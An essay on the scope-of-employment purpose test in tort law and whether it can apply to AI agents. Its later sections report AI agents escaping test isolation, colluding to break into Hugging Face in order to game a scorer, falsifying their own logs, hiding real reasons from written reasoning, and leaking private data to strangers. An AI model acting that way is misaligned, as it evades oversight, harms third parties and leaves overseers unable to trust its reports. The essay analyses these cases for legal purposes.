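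Geistfeld's more basic objection is that agency law has no good account of why an employer is responsible for conduct it forbade. Agency law easily explains why an employer is liable for a tort it authorized, since a person who acts through someone else is treated as acting himself. But a courier company must also pay when a driver speeds against its orders and hits a pedestrian, even though the driver's wish to serve the company did not authorize him to speed.

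The 1958 edition did offer a rationale in § 8A, under which an agent has an "inherent" power to affect his principal. This power comes from the agency relation itself and exists to protect people the agent deals with or harms. Geistfeld replies that the pedestrian would have been better protected if the driver had obeyed the order. The driver's power to disobey helps the pedestrian only by giving the pedestrian access to the company's money, and courts do not accept wealth alone as a reason for liability. Geistfeld adds that the 2006 edition gives no rationale for liability in these cases. That is a little unfair to its drafters, who did say that an employer can reduce torts by controlling how people work, though he has separate objections to that argument.

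He also complains that nobody can say what counts as serving the employer. Two cases that Dobson reprints show the problem. In *Christensen v. Swenson* (1994), a security guard at a Utah steel plant drove across the road to buy a cup of soup during a ten-to-fifteen-minute break and collided with a motorcycle on her way back. Utah's highest court let a jury decide whether she was partly serving her employer, because employees work better when they have eaten and she was hurrying back to her post. In *Miller v. Reiman-Wuerth* (1979), a carpenter in Wyoming had a collision on the way back from depositing his paycheck. The plaintiffs argued that such errands made employees happier and so more efficient. The Wyoming court accepted that the employer gained some benefit but ruled in its favor, because the same argument would count employees as at work even on vacation.

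Geistfeld thinks *Christensen* makes more sense as a case about risk. The short breaks encouraged guards to rush, which made a crash more likely. But the Wyoming employer also expected the carpenter to take no longer than he needed, so a test based on risk would not make these cases easy to decide either.

### What the defenders can answer

Daniel Harris's argument, described earlier, answers part of this. He argues that a corporation liable only for authorized torts could disown all the others. In a passage that Geistfeld quotes, Harris calls the result a "two-tiered system of justice".

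This is a good reason for holding the courier company liable when a driver speeds against orders. It does not show why liability should end when an employee acts from private motives, because ordinary people are also liable for what they do out of spite. Harris still needs a rule for deciding which of an employee's acts count as the corporation's own. The employee's purpose is a plausible basis for that rule, since what a company does is largely what its people do when they are trying to run it.

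Dalley defends agency law differently. She regards using agents as a technology that lets a person do more than she could alone, and thinks the law should put the consequences where they would have fallen if she had acted herself. If the owner of the courier company had delivered the parcels herself and driven too fast, she would have had to pay the pedestrian, but she would have had no reason to punch her driver's old enemy. On this view, the law can treat the two victims differently without assuming that the company authorized either act.

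But her theory also covers private wrongs that the employer could foresee. She therefore answers Geistfeld's question about forbidden acts better than the complaint that victims like Burton go uncompensated. The clinic had given Johnson the power to withhold Burton's medication, so his job did more than bring the two of them together. A court that looks only at his motive ignores the power his job gave him.

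### Asking about risk instead of motive

A few courts have replaced the purpose test with one based on risk. In *Carr v. William C. Crowell Co.* (1946), an employee on a California construction site threw a hammer at a man after an argument. The employer pointed out that throwing a hammer at someone did nothing for its business. Justice Roger Traynor held that it was enough for liability that the injury resulted from a dispute "arising out of the employment". He reasoned that people bring their tempers to work along with their skills, so the risk of such injuries is part of employing them.

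California courts now ask whether the employee's conduct was "not so unusual or startling" that it would be unfair to make the business bear the loss. This differs from foreseeability in negligence cases, where the question is whether the defendant should have taken precautions. Dobson includes *Bussard v. Minimed* (2003), in which a clerical worker felt ill after her employer had the office sprayed with pesticide overnight, drove home at noon and ran into the back of a car. The court held that her being on her way home did not by itself entitle the employer to judgment. The drive served no purpose of the employer's, but her job had helped make her unfit to drive.

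The best-known attack on the motive test came from Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A Coast Guard seaman returned drunk to his ship, which was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. He turned some wheels on the drydock wall, and the dock and the ship partly sank. He plainly did not do this to serve the Coast Guard. Friendly thought it unrealistic to treat him so differently from Learned Hand's drunken boatswain. He held the government liable because a business cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities".

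Friendly did set limits. The government would not have been liable if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he was drinking, or had met his wife's lover on the drydock and shot him. The shooting would have come from his domestic life and happened on the drydock only by chance.

Most American courts have nonetheless declined to follow California and Friendly. In 1999, however, the Canadian Supreme Court adopted much the same approach in a case about sexual abuse at a treatment facility for emotionally disturbed children. The 2006 Restatement gives a reason for caution, which the Iowa Supreme Court quotes in *Martin v. Tovar* (2023). Employers can foresee "mishaps and slippage" in the work itself, but deliberate wrongdoing is always foreseeable in a looser sense, "given human frailty", and if that sense were enough, almost nothing would be outside the scope of employment.

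Courts also worry about how far the reasoning would extend. Both California's version and Friendly's borrow from the no-fault rules of workers' compensation. Gary Schwartz, whom Geistfeld quotes, points out that knife cuts are characteristic of selling knives, and passenger injuries of running buses. Courts do not make knife sellers and bus companies pay for all of these injuries. If a business should pay for harm just because it is a normal cost of doing business, it is hard to see why the victim should have to show that an employee did anything wrong.

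In *Burton* the obstacle was precedent. Burton asked the Utah Supreme Court to adopt a foreseeability test, and the court replied that a party asking it to overrule its own cases bears a "heavy" burden. She had not shown how often victims go uncompensated under the existing rule. The clinic said employers had bought insurance for claims of careless hiring and supervision but not for the vicarious claims that a new test would allow. Burton disputed this, and the court said it could not tell who was right. It acknowledged that reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere and suggested that she and others try the legislature.

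That is a respectable reason for leaving the law unchanged, but the court did not treat the alternative fairly. It described *Bushey* as a case in which a drunken sailor accidentally crashed a boat into a dock while trying to do his job. If the sailor had been trying to do his job, he would have satisfied the motive test, and Friendly would not have needed a new one.

### Did the job raise the risk?

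Geistfeld thinks courts were right to reject a loose foreseeability test and proposes a narrower one taken from ordinary tort law. He illustrates it with *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), in which a tree fell on a speeding railcar. At a proper speed, the car would not have been under the tree when it fell. But speeding does not make trees more likely to fall, so the court treated the accident as a coincidence and did not let the speeding bar the plaintiff's claim.

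Geistfeld would ask the same about a job. A victim would have to show that the job foreseeably raised the risk of this kind of wrong above the risk that exists outside work, and that the extra risk led to the injury. The courier driver's old enemy would still lose, because the delivery route put the two men on the same street but did not make the driver more likely to attack him. The pedestrian would still win, because people trying to get a job done are predictably careless or overzealous at times. A victim could still use the employee's purpose to show that a risk came from the job, but could also show it in other ways.

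Burton could say that she depended on Johnson for pain medication and saw him alone. Chamallas proposes similar criteria, under which an employer would be liable if it materially increased the risk by giving employees power over vulnerable people or regularly placing them in intimate contact with clients or customers.

This seems to explain what was special about Burton's case better than the purpose test does, but a court would find the background level hard to measure. Sexual assault is common at work and elsewhere, as Geistfeld concedes, and the average American worker spends about a third of the week on work. Many assaults will therefore happen at work even if work does nothing to cause them. He compares this to a New York case in which an attacker dragged a woman off the street into a housing project whose locks did not work. She lost her claim against the landlord partly because attackers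 could use plenty of other "nooks and crannies" in the city.

Burton might not win under Geistfeld's approach. Geistfeld would let courts exempt categories of employers for stated policy reasons, and he gives health care as an example, because liability without fault might raise its cost or reduce its supply. He prefers this to the California Supreme Court's approach in *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), where an ultrasound technician had assaulted a patient after tricking her into thinking the touching was part of the examination. The court applied a foreseeability test and still ruled for the hospital, saying that the hospital had set the stage but "the script was entirely of his own, independent invention". A court that openly exempted hospitals would at least have to defend the exemption, but the patient would still lose.

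He also points out that employers who think it unfair to pay for a wrong that did not benefit them can recover the money from the employee. In practice employers rarely try, and if the employee could repay them, it would often have been worthwhile for the victim to sue the employee directly.

### Claims that need no purpose to serve

A victim who cannot prove that the employee acted with a purpose to serve the employer may still have a claim against the employer. Section 219(2) of the 1958 edition lists the situations in which an employer is liable for a tort outside the scope of employment. The 2006 edition covers most of them in separate sections.

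| Basis of the claim | 1958 edition | 2006 edition | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer intended it | § 219(2)(a) | § 7.04 | The employer meant the employee to do the act or, under the 1958 text, meant its consequences |
| The employer was careless | § 219(2)(b) | § 7.05 | The employer took too little care in choosing, training, supervising or keeping the employee, and this caused the harm |
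| The employer had a duty it could not delegate | § 219(2)(c) | § 7.06 | The law made the employer itself responsible for protecting the victim, and the employee's act breached that duty |
| Apparent authority | § 219(2)(d), first part | § 7.08 | The employee seemed to act for the employer, the employer had given people reason to believe he could, and what he did with that authority was the tort or hid it |
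| The job helped him do it | § 219(2)(d), second part | Dropped | The existence of the agency relation aided the employee in committing the tort |

An employer that tells a driver to beat up a customer is liable even if the driver obeys only because he enjoys it. Such cases are simple but rare. The driver is liable too, because being someone's agent does not relieve him of responsibility to third parties.

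The most widely available claim is that the employer itself was careless. Burton's claims for negligence and negligent supervision survived her appeal, and she could still win on them. The clinic ended its relationship with Johnson after a patient complained, so her case may depend largely on whether anything should have alerted it sooner, or whether a careful clinic would have supervised him more closely anyway. A jury may also award punitive damages if the employer's own misconduct was flagrant, but it cannot justifiably do so against a blameless employer. Because the employee's motive is irrelevant to a negligence claim, such a claim is also an obvious one to consider against a company whose AI helpers do harm.

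*Martin v. Tovar* shows how hard it can be to find a warning sign. At about 2 a.m., police in Muscatine, Iowa, arrested a drunk driver. Officer Thomas Tovar gave the man's passenger, Shari Martin, who was also drunk, a courtesy ride to her hotel. He followed her to her room and raped her. He had turned off his body microphone, and he lied to the dispatcher about where he was. A jury convicted him of sexual abuse.

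Martin's claims against the city were all vicarious, but she tried to show that the rape was foreseeable with the kind of evidence a negligent supervision claim would need. Tovar had poor evaluations, the department had demoted him from detective for misconduct, and his girlfriend had once made a domestic abuse complaint and later dropped it. The Iowa Supreme Court agreed that he was a substandard officer but found nothing to suggest that he would rape someone. Another woman said he had assaulted her in the basement of the police station several years earlier, but she had told only her boyfriend before Martin sued, so the city could not have acted on it.

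A duty that cannot be delegated usually matters when someone hires an independent contractor. If a painter hired to work from a scaffold above a sidewalk carelessly drops a bucket on a passerby, the building's owner may have to pay, even though the owner had no control over how the painter worked. Courts reserve this treatment for responsibilities they think are too important to the community for an employer to hand over, and it is difficult to predict which ones will qualify. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, whom Geistfeld quotes, call the doctrine "a sort of wildcard".

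Apparent authority is most useful when an employee lies. It may well help the man whom the warehouse manager defamed in a reference letter, even if her letter was outside the scope of her employment. She wrote it as the warehouse's manager, and the new company had good reason to read it as the warehouse's reference. Under § 7.08, the man can argue that the letter was a tort committed with apparent authority. If that argument succeeds, her private motive is no defense.

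Apparent authority usually helps victims of assault less. A woman may accept a ride because a police officer is in uniform, but the uniform gives her no reason to believe that the city has authorized him to rape her, and Martin did not argue otherwise. A patient has a somewhat better argument if a technician tricks her into thinking that an assault is part of an examination, because she believes throughout that she is dealing with the hospital.

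### When the job helps the employee

Read literally, the last rule in § 219(2) would help far more victims, because it makes the employer liable whenever the agency relation "aided" the employee in committing the tort.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Sherman v. State of Delaware Department of Public Safety* (2018) applied it to the shoplifting suspect's claim, which the same court had allowed to proceed in 2013. In March 2009 a state police officer arrested the woman at a shopping mall. By her account, he told her he would take her home if she performed oral sex on him, and otherwise she would spend the weekend in jail. He first denied that anything had happened. After investigators found DNA evidence on her jacket, he said she had started it. The officer killed himself soon after his own arrest, and the woman died in 2015 while the suit was pending.

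In 2013 the court had reasoned that the assault could count as a service to the police because the officer was transporting a prisoner. A jury then had to decide whether he had demanded oral sex partly to serve the state, although nobody had claimed that he did, and it found for the state. In 2018 the court admitted that it should never have left the question to a jury. It held that under § 228 the employee must intend the wrongful act itself to serve the employer, so Delaware no longer follows the broad reading of purpose it adopted in 2013.

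The Delaware Supreme Court still held the state liable to her estate under two parts of § 219(2), because the officer's position had helped him obtain sex and because the state had a nondelegable duty to protect people under arrest. A suspect who tries to get away from an arresting officer, even peacefully, commits a crime, and she may reasonably fear that nobody will believe her if she reports him. The court also thought the police were best placed to adopt policies against such abuse.

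The Iowa Supreme Court rejected the "aided" rule in Martin's case because it could find no limit to it. A barista who poisons a customer's coffee can do so only because of the job, and a utility worker who assaults a woman in her home may have got in by wearing the company's uniform. The Iowa court took these examples from a federal court in New Mexico, which had nonetheless predicted that New Mexico's courts would apply the rule in the case it was deciding. The U.S. Supreme Court had seen the same difficulty in *Ellerth*, since most jobs bring employees into regular contact with possible victims. Under the federal employment discrimination statute, it applied a limited version of the rule to supervisors' harassment of their subordinates.

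The Iowa court also relied on a state statute that limits cities' liability to torts within the scope of employment or duties, and on a note that the American Law Institute has added to the 1958 edition. In the note, the Institute disowns the "aided" rule on the ground that its members never approved it.

The facts of the two cases also differ, since nobody alleged that Tovar had threatened to arrest Martin unless she had sex with him. Justice Oxley, who agreed with the result, wrote separately to say that the court was not deciding such a case, and thought a jury would probably have to decide whether the officer was furthering his police duties. But that jury would face much the same question that the Delaware court had come to regard as a mistake. An officer who demands sex in exchange for not making an arrest is using his police powers, but he is hardly trying to serve the police.

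Some courts have limited the rule instead of rejecting it. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to extend *Sherman* to a teacher who had abused a student, because a teacher's influence is not the same as a police officer's power to coerce. Vermont's courts have applied the rule to a police officer but not to a church pastor. These limits leave out many people who had little chance of protecting themselves.

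The Alaska Supreme Court found a more general limit in *Ayuluk v. Red Oaks Assisted Living* (2009), which Geistfeld describes. A caregiver had sexually assaulted a mentally impaired resident. The court told the jury to decide whether the job gave the employee substantial power over the victim's important needs, and whether that power played a substantial role in causing the sexual contact. New Mexico adopted a similar rule in 2016. A barista has no such power over a customer, nor does a utility worker over a householder. Burton would have had a strong claim under the Alaska rule, because Johnson could withhold her medication and, by her account, threatened to do so.

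## Whether an AI system can have a purpose to serve

Every rule described so far assumes that a person did the harm. Suppose the courier company uses an AI agent, a system that takes a goal and chooses its own steps toward it, to collect unpaid delivery charges. A customer refuses to pay, and the system emails his employer, falsely calling him a thief. If a clerk had sent that email to get the money, the company would very probably be liable under either Restatement. But there are two obstacles in agency law to treating the system as a clerk.

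Under § 1.01 of the Third Restatement, agency is a relationship between two persons, and § 1.04(5) limits "person" to individuals, organizations and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. In a comment to § 1.04, the drafters added that a computer program cannot be an agent and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in ways nobody expected. An "AI agent" is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and it cannot be an employee, because an employee is a kind of agent.

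Vicarious liability also requires a tort by the employee, and software has no legal duties to breach. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, compares harm from a machine's own learned behavior to harm from a natural event. If no human was careless, the victim may have nobody to sue.

The courier company could still be liable for the email. The customer could claim that the company set up the system carelessly, or that an email its software sent in the company's name is the company's own statement. Neither claim depends on the system's purpose. The purpose-to-serve test would apply to the system only if a court extended it by analogy or a legislature wrote it into a new rule.

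### Reading purpose from conduct

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the lack of a mind should not prevent courts from finding intent. In their view, the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, and courts have always inferred it from conduct. In a Virginia case, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm had to go through with the sale, although he said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Corporations have no minds either, but courts convict them of crimes that require intent. A court could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the system is conscious or making it a legal person. The person or company behind the system would be responsible.

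One proposal would have courts consider how much the system does on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal past obstacles, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque its workings are, and how risky the setting is. To test persistence, its proponents told an AI agent to build a server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It finished most often in the trials with the most obstacles, apparently because it abandoned its first approach instead of patching it. In a second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software license a hundred times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

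For torts, Gervais and Nay apply § 7.07 almost directly. The deployer, the person or company that puts the system to work, gives it standing instructions called a system prompt. A broad prompt would create a broad scope of employment, covering "all actions in service of that mandate". Under this approach, the courier company would be liable for the email because it told the system to collect debts and the system accused the customer in order to collect one.

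That case is easy, though, because the agent in the first experiment kept to the goal the researchers had given it. A system that kept just as persistently to a goal nobody had given it would look equally purposeful, but it would not have a purpose to serve anyone. The second sentence of § 7.07(2), on independent courses of conduct, is meant for that situation, but Gervais and Nay quote only the first.

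The comparison with contracts is also imperfect. The man who sold his farm lost because his private state of mind did not matter, but the purpose test distinguishes between two store guards whose searches look the same but whose motives differ.

Courts could perhaps draw the same distinction for an AI system by asking what it would have done if the facts had been different. If the collection system would have called the customer a thief even after he had paid, it was not doing so to get the money. Jurors could answer that question without an opinion on machine consciousness, and they reason about people in much the same way.

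Huberman had proposed something similar in 2021, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behavior by its goals and reasons rather than its mechanics. Deployers would be liable for torts that autonomous machines commit in the course of deployment, and the machines would be "pure legal agents" without being legal persons. Huberman thinks existing law leaves a gap. Negligence requires a foreseeable risk, and learned behavior is hard to foresee. The strict liability that applies to explosives does not fit either, since a self-driving car may be safer than a human driver.

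In Huberman's account, a machine's ultimate goals are not its own, because people program those goals into it to advance human interests. If that is always true, the machine always has a purpose to serve someone, and a purpose condition would exclude almost nothing. The scope of deployment would then have to depend on something else, such as the task. Huberman's assumption was reasonable for surgical robots and self-driving cars, but it is less safe for systems that can adopt intermediate goals their deployers would reject.

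### Standards of conduct, employees and doubts about the fit

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the opposite premise. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), which Gervais and Nay quote, they describe AI programs as resembling agents that have no intentions but "create risks of harm to people". They say the law can either ascribe an intention to such actors or hold them to a standard of behavior, usually reasonableness. Under the second approach, the system's purpose would be irrelevant, and a court would ask whether a reasonably careful debt collector would have called the customer a thief.

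The law already treats animals in roughly this way. Gervais and Nay point out that someone who keeps an animal known to be dangerous is strictly liable for the harm it does, and courts do not have to decide what the animal wanted.

A standard of behavior cannot fully replace the purpose test, because it determines whether an act was reasonable, not whether the employer is liable for it. The courier driver's punch was unreasonable by any standard, but the company still does not have to pay for it. Someone who wants to judge AI systems by reasonableness must also decide whether their deployers should be liable for every unreasonable act or only for some.

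There is a good argument for making deployers liable for more of these acts than employers are. The man with the broken nose can sue the driver, who may be able to pay damages, but the customer whom the AI system defamed cannot sue the system. If its act is outside the scope of deployment, the customer has no claim unless he can prove that some person or company was at fault.

Other scholars would treat the system as an employee. Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes doing so for liability purposes when a company substantially controls an algorithm and substantially benefits from it. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with software. Anat Lior has also proposed applying respondeat superior to AI. But the purpose test matters most under this approach, because a company that must answer for software as it would for a clerk can also argue,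 as it could about a clerk, that the software was not trying to serve it.

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues doubt that the doctrine fits AI agents at all. Courts decide the scope of employment partly by looking for human failings such as "intoxication, fatigue, or personal motives", which Cheong and colleagues think AI agents do not have. This objection is weaker than it seems, because even if AI systems never had motives of their own, courts could still apply the purpose condition, and every act would satisfy it.

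Their objection about the number of people involved is more serious. One company trains the model, another may run it, a third builds a product around it, and a user tells it what to do. The courier company's collection system may therefore have no single employer to serve. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Such a model may serve the company that wrote its system prompt while appearing to serve the shopper. The Restatements allow mixed purposes, so a court could find that the model was serving both, but the court would first have to decide which of them counted as the employer.

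An AI agent may also end up serving a stranger. In one case that Cheong and colleagues describe, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. A clerk who gives files to an impostor is usually still trying to serve his employer, because he thinks the request is genuine. That explanation is less convincing for software that cannot reliably tell its owner from other people. In another case, the agent recognized that it should consult its owner about a stranger's request but complied without doing so, which looks even less like an honest mistake.

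Cheong and colleagues would still place liability on whoever can best manage the risk. They suggest strict liability for defined kinds of harm, and presumptions against a defendant who controls the evidence. Neither would require a victim to prove the system's motive.

### The evidence a court would have

If a court did apply the purpose test to the collection system, it would probably begin with the system's instructions. Instructions should be better evidence of purpose for an AI system than for a human employee, because they are among the direct causes of the system's behavior. But AI systems also fail to follow instructions, often without any competing motive. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models scored below 25 percent at following instructions about how to reason. A system's failure to follow its deployer's instructions is therefore weak evidence that it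 was pursuing a purpose of its own.

A court could also look at the system's logs, since an AI agent may leave a much fuller record of what it did than any employee. The collection system's log would probably show every message it exchanged with the customer and every file it opened before it accused him.

Many systems also write out their reasoning before they act, which looks like ideal evidence of purpose. An employee, by contrast, usually explains himself after someone has sued, when he may have a job or money to protect. If the collection system wrote "he will pay if his boss finds out" just before sending the email, most jurors would think they knew why the system sent it.

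An AI system's written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced it, so conclusions about its motives drawn from that reasoning might be wrong. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which researchers arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models picked up the pattern and gave plausible explanations that did not mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and measured how often models that used a hint to reach their answer mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the results do not show how often newer ones omit their real reasons, but they do show that a court should not treat a motive's absence from the written reasoning as proof that the system did not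 have it.

A system's written reason is more convincing when it is discreditable, since it is hard to see why the system would invent such a reason. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be better evidence that a system had a particular purpose than that it lacked one.

A court could also order the parties to run the system again, which it can't do with an employee. An expert could give the collection system the same task a thousand times, changing one fact at a time. If the system accused customers only when they owed money, that would be good evidence that it was trying to collect. If it accused them whenever they were rude, a jury might conclude that the debt was at most a minor reason for the accusations. The fifty trials that Gervais and Nay ran are a simple version of this method. The method works only if the same model is still available and behaves in the test as it did at work.

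The defendant will usually control all this evidence. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a company that deploys a system and cannot explain what the system did. That seems particularly sensible for the purpose test, because a company that benefits when no purpose is found would otherwise have a reason to keep poor records.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had to break into practice targets. Hundreds of them instead broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident let outside researchers study the motives of AI agents that had harmed a third party. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work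 for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt was working for it under contract.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the people who built the test had not realized that some targets could not be broken into by the required method. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail.

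Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it pass them on tasks they could not do, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and one described such an act in its reasoning as "altruistic".

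This conclusion is based on unusually rich evidence, including more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But in about 7 percent of these records, the agent had falsified part of its own action log, although the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, which makes it more useful as evidence of their motives.

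The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run new tests on the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it. A court would therefore have had to rely on the records.

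Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its losses in a state that had extended the purpose test to AI systems. The agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Whether that served any purpose of OpenAI depends largely on how one describes it.

Hugging Face could argue that the agents wanted to pass a test that OpenAI had told them to pass. Their method was forbidden, but disobedience alone does not free an employer from liability. A salesman who lies to customers to meet his quota is serving his employer as well as himself. The agents had no salary or career to protect, so it is hard to identify a private interest they could have been serving instead. If OpenAI had trained them in a way that rewarded high scores, it would also be partly responsible for their interest in the scorer. Similarly, a company that pays its drivers by the parcel gives them a reason to speed, so it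 would have a weak argument that a speeding driver was acting for himself.

OpenAI could reply that it ran the test to find out what its models could do. A false pass would defeat that purpose. Unlike the salesman, whose lies at least produce sales, an agent that tricks the scorer produces only a wrong measurement. The agent is more like an employee who breaks into an examiner's office to see how she will mark his professional exam. His employer told him to take the exam and may want him to pass, but he is not doing the employer's work when he breaks in.

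OpenAI has the better argument on the main motive, because the agents were trying to obtain passes they knew they had not earned. Wijk and colleagues give two reasons why agents joined the attack, and neither was a wish to help OpenAI. Helping a colleague can be part of the job, but the agents being helped were trying to deceive the company.

The answer may differ among the 700 agents. Some received assignments from other agents and may have mistaken those assignments for legitimate instructions. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Any agents that joined the attack because of such a mistake could satisfy the purpose condition, as a clerk deceived by an impostor could, even though the agents directing them did not.

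Under § 228, Hugging Face would also have to meet the other conditions. Breaking into computer systems was, broadly described, the kind of thing the agents had been set to do. But OpenAI had authorized them to do it only inside a closed test, and an attack on an outside company was far beyond that limit, so Hugging Face would probably fail the place requirement even if it met the purpose requirement. It also could not rely on the agents' earlier, legitimate attempts at their tasks, because the D.C. Court of Appeals looks back only to the moments before a tort, and many of these agents had been planning ways to cheat for hours or days.

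Section 7.07 sets no separate limit of place, and any purpose of the employer is enough. Hugging Face could also argue that the agents' conduct was subject to OpenAI's control, because OpenAI could have shut them down. OpenAI had not noticed the attack, but an opportunity to control may be enough. The attack also grew directly out of the assigned tasks, so Hugging Face could call it an escalation of the work rather than a departure from it.

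That last argument is hard to accept. The fast-food manager who slams his fist into the trays is still dealing with his customer's complaint. The agents had turned from the targets OpenAI had given them to a company that had no part in the test. They resemble the trucker who leaves his truck to threaten another motorist, though their reason for leaving had more to do with the job than his did. A court would probably find an independent course of conduct under § 7.07 too, but the case would be closer than under § 228. Hugging Face would have its best chance if the agents believed they were following OpenAI's instructions.

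### What California pleaded

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance, which is roughly an interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The complaint does not begin with the agents' motives. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

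The California Attorney General's opening allegations concern OpenAI's own decisions. He alleges that the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous; missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped; and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". These allegations assert direct liability, so the agents' motives are irrelevant.

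He also calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which attributes the agents' acts to the company without arguing about scope. This is consistent with the Third Restatement's view of a program as an instrument of its user. It also avoids an awkward dispute, because OpenAI could more easily present the agents as independent if the state said more about their own aims.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also cited the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. This response may be a reasonable answer to a charge of unusual carelessness, but it does not help OpenAI much on foreseeability. If every laboratory knows its agents may act against instructions, OpenAI could have expected its own might.

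A damages suit by Hugging Face would raise vicarious liability more directly, but it still might not involve motive, because California has replaced the purpose test with one based on risk. If a court extended the risk test to AI agents, the history of earlier escapes would help Hugging Face, and the agents' reasons for attacking it would matter much less.

The incident was also an easy one because OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the test, so nobody had to decide which of several companies was the agents' principal. In the courier company's case, the developer could blame the company's instructions for the false email, and the company could blame the developer's model.

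### Laws that leave motive out

Courts and legislatures have mostly dealt with harm by AI systems without asking about the system's purpose. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful death case over a chatbot user's suicide, a federal court in Florida considered the chatbot's design and the risks its makers should have foreseen. Gervais and Nay observe that the court did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defects. According to Cheong and colleagues, it also adds presumptions to help victims who lack the producer's information.

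California has gone further in one respect with AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The courier company could not answer the customer's claim by arguing that its collection system had acted autonomously in calling him a thief.

However, AB 316 does not create a new claim. The customer would still have to prove that the company was careless, or establish some other basis for liability, and the company could still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. The statute also does not mention motive. If a California court adopted the purpose test for AI systems, which is unlikely given the state's existing law, a company might argue that it was not raising autonomy as a defense. Under § 228, the victim must prove a purpose to serve, so the company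 would only be pointing out that he had not done so. A court should be reluctant to accept that argument, because "the system was not acting for us" is very close to "the system acted autonomously", and the statute would achieve little if defendants could avoid it by changing the wording.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would deal with the problem more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026. If the final text did that, a developer could not escape liability by showing that its model had pursued an aim the developer never gave it, though the same evidence could win the case for the developer under the purpose test.

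## Whether the test rewards making helpers with purposes of their own

If courts extended the purpose test to AI systems, a company might be better off with a system that was not trying to serve it, and might deliberately build one.

Human employers have little chance to do this. A courier company hires drivers who formed their loyalties and grudges long before they applied. It can screen them and pay them by the parcel, but it can't design a driver who has no interest in deliveries and makes them by accident. Someone who builds an AI helper has far more choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, considers an agent that builds a more capable successor and "gets to decide exactly what the successor agent looks like".

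Under the purpose test, a helper's act counts as its maker's only if the helper meant, at least partly, to serve the maker. An unintended benefit to the maker is not enough. The argument is that the maker can therefore give the helper a goal unrelated to the maker's interests, except that pursuing it happens to make the maker money. The maker keeps the money, and the people whom the helper harms cannot make the maker pay.

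Suppose the courier company wants customers to pay their overdue delivery charges. Instead of a collection system, it builds a helper that aims only to keep a complete public register of people with unpaid debts. The helper doesn't care whether anyone pays, but many customers pay the company to get off the register. One day the helper lists a man who owes nothing, and he loses a job offer. If a clerk had listed him in order to collect a debt, the company would very probably be liable. But the helper listed him only to complete the register, so the company can argue that the helper wasn't serving the company.

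Present law does not apply the purpose test to AI systems, so none of this can happen now. The argument is a reason to be careful about extending the test to them.

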